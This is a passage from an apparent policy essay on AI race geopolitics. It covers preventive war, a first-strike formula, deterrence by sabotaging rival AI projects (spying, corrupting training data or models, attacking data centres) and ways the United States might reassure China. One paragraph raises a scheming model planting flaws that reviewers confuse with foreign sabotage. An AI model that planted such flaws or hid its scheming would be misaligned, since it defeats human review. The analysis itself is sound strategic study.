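Fear of a rival state's breakthrough could lead to war before the breakthrough happened. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a government might not attack an AI programme either, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, a strike might not destroy the programme, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons.

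They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. Inspectors can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so governments could also misjudge their chances, and two states might each expect to win. Taiwan is another danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already threatens to cause a conflict between the United States and China.

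*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to explain why ordinary nuclear deterrence might not restrain an AI race. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, V the value of success, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of striking. Striking first is worthwhile only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π

With D at 1,000 and I at 10, a state that is 90% sure of success will strike if V is above about 122. If it is only 10% sure, V must be above 9,100. A rival that can reliably retaliate therefore makes a first strike unattractive. In the paper's AI race, the loser can't retaliate because the winner dominates completely, and both suffer if the winner loses control of its AI, so a state gains no safety by waiting. This conclusion depends on the assumption that winning brings complete domination, which Fearon's argument about countermeasures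 gives reason to doubt.

### Deterrence through sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to deter the leader before it wins. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or the model. If that failed, they could attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre itself.

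*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage by rival states already exists, because large data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could still sabotage it through hackers or insiders. The paper recommends that states make the threat more stable by agreeing on what each type of attack would mean, placing data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a service that answers customers' questions.

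They reject a purely voluntary halt because armed forces want many of the capabilities it would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of developing them in secret. Sabotage could serve as the penalty for breaking a review limit. A state that refused inspections or ran far more research agents than its people could check would risk losing its AI project to sabotage.

The penalty deters a violator only if rivals can discover the project and stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats both conditions as necessary for stability. If a rival has a 70% chance of finding a secret project in time and a 60% chance of disabling it once it is found, the project has a 58% chance of surviving. A government might accept those odds if it expected the project to bring it world dominance. A project small enough to run outside a large data centre would have a better chance of surviving.

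Carlsmith finds the arrangement "dangerously unstable", partly because it fails if countries learn to defend themselves. Better security for American models, which IFP recommends to stop theft, could also make American projects harder to sabotage. China might then have to choose between accepting an American breakthrough and bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states agree not to fortify their largest data centres, much as the superpowers restricted missile defences in 1972. But a data centre left open to foreign spies would be hard to protect from terrorists and criminals.

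An attack could also escalate. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over AI research that looked harmless, although they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If a violator doesn't believe a threat of attack, the threat won't deter it, and carrying out the threat could start the war it was meant to prevent.

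Secret sabotage would also make human review harder, because reviewers who found a planted flaw in a model's code would have to work out whether a foreign agent or the model itself had put it there. If they blamed the wrong one, the company might keep using a scheming model or discard a safe one. So while the threat of sabotage could slow down a dangerous project, it could also make the surviving projects harder to trust.

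### Reassuring rivals

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might protect itself from a preventive war by convincing its rivals that it is committed to not threatening their survival, even if powerful AI made that easy. They point out that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability instead of for the best chance of winning.

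Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that would restrain the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made it much more powerful. The second, the type shift problem, is that a peaceful government might become aggressive or lose an election to an aggressive one. A president who breaks a public promise ordinarily faces criticism, but American voters might not punish one who broke a promise to a rival and gained from it.

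The United States could take steps that would be more convincing than a promise, though some depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Patell and Guest's options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave, and using hardware to keep AI from having certain capabilities. They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible to threaten a rival's survival.

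Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reassurance when rivals are uncertain. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, a 40% chance that the United States would be the country to get it, and a 50% chance that Washington would then use it to threaten China's survival. Together these imply a 10% chance of such a threat. If China would risk war only above 8%, Washington could prevent an attack by persuading China that the chance of hostile use was 30%, which would reduce the overall chance to 6%. If China were certain that the United States would get the advantage, Washington would have to persuade it that the chance of hostile use was below 8%. The reassurance might also need to last only until China caught up.

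A review limit could help by making an American breakthrough less likely while the limit lasted, which would lower the 40% in this example. But China would need evidence that American companies were complying, and Chinese leaders would still worry that Washington might drop the limit as soon as the United States had a decisive lead.
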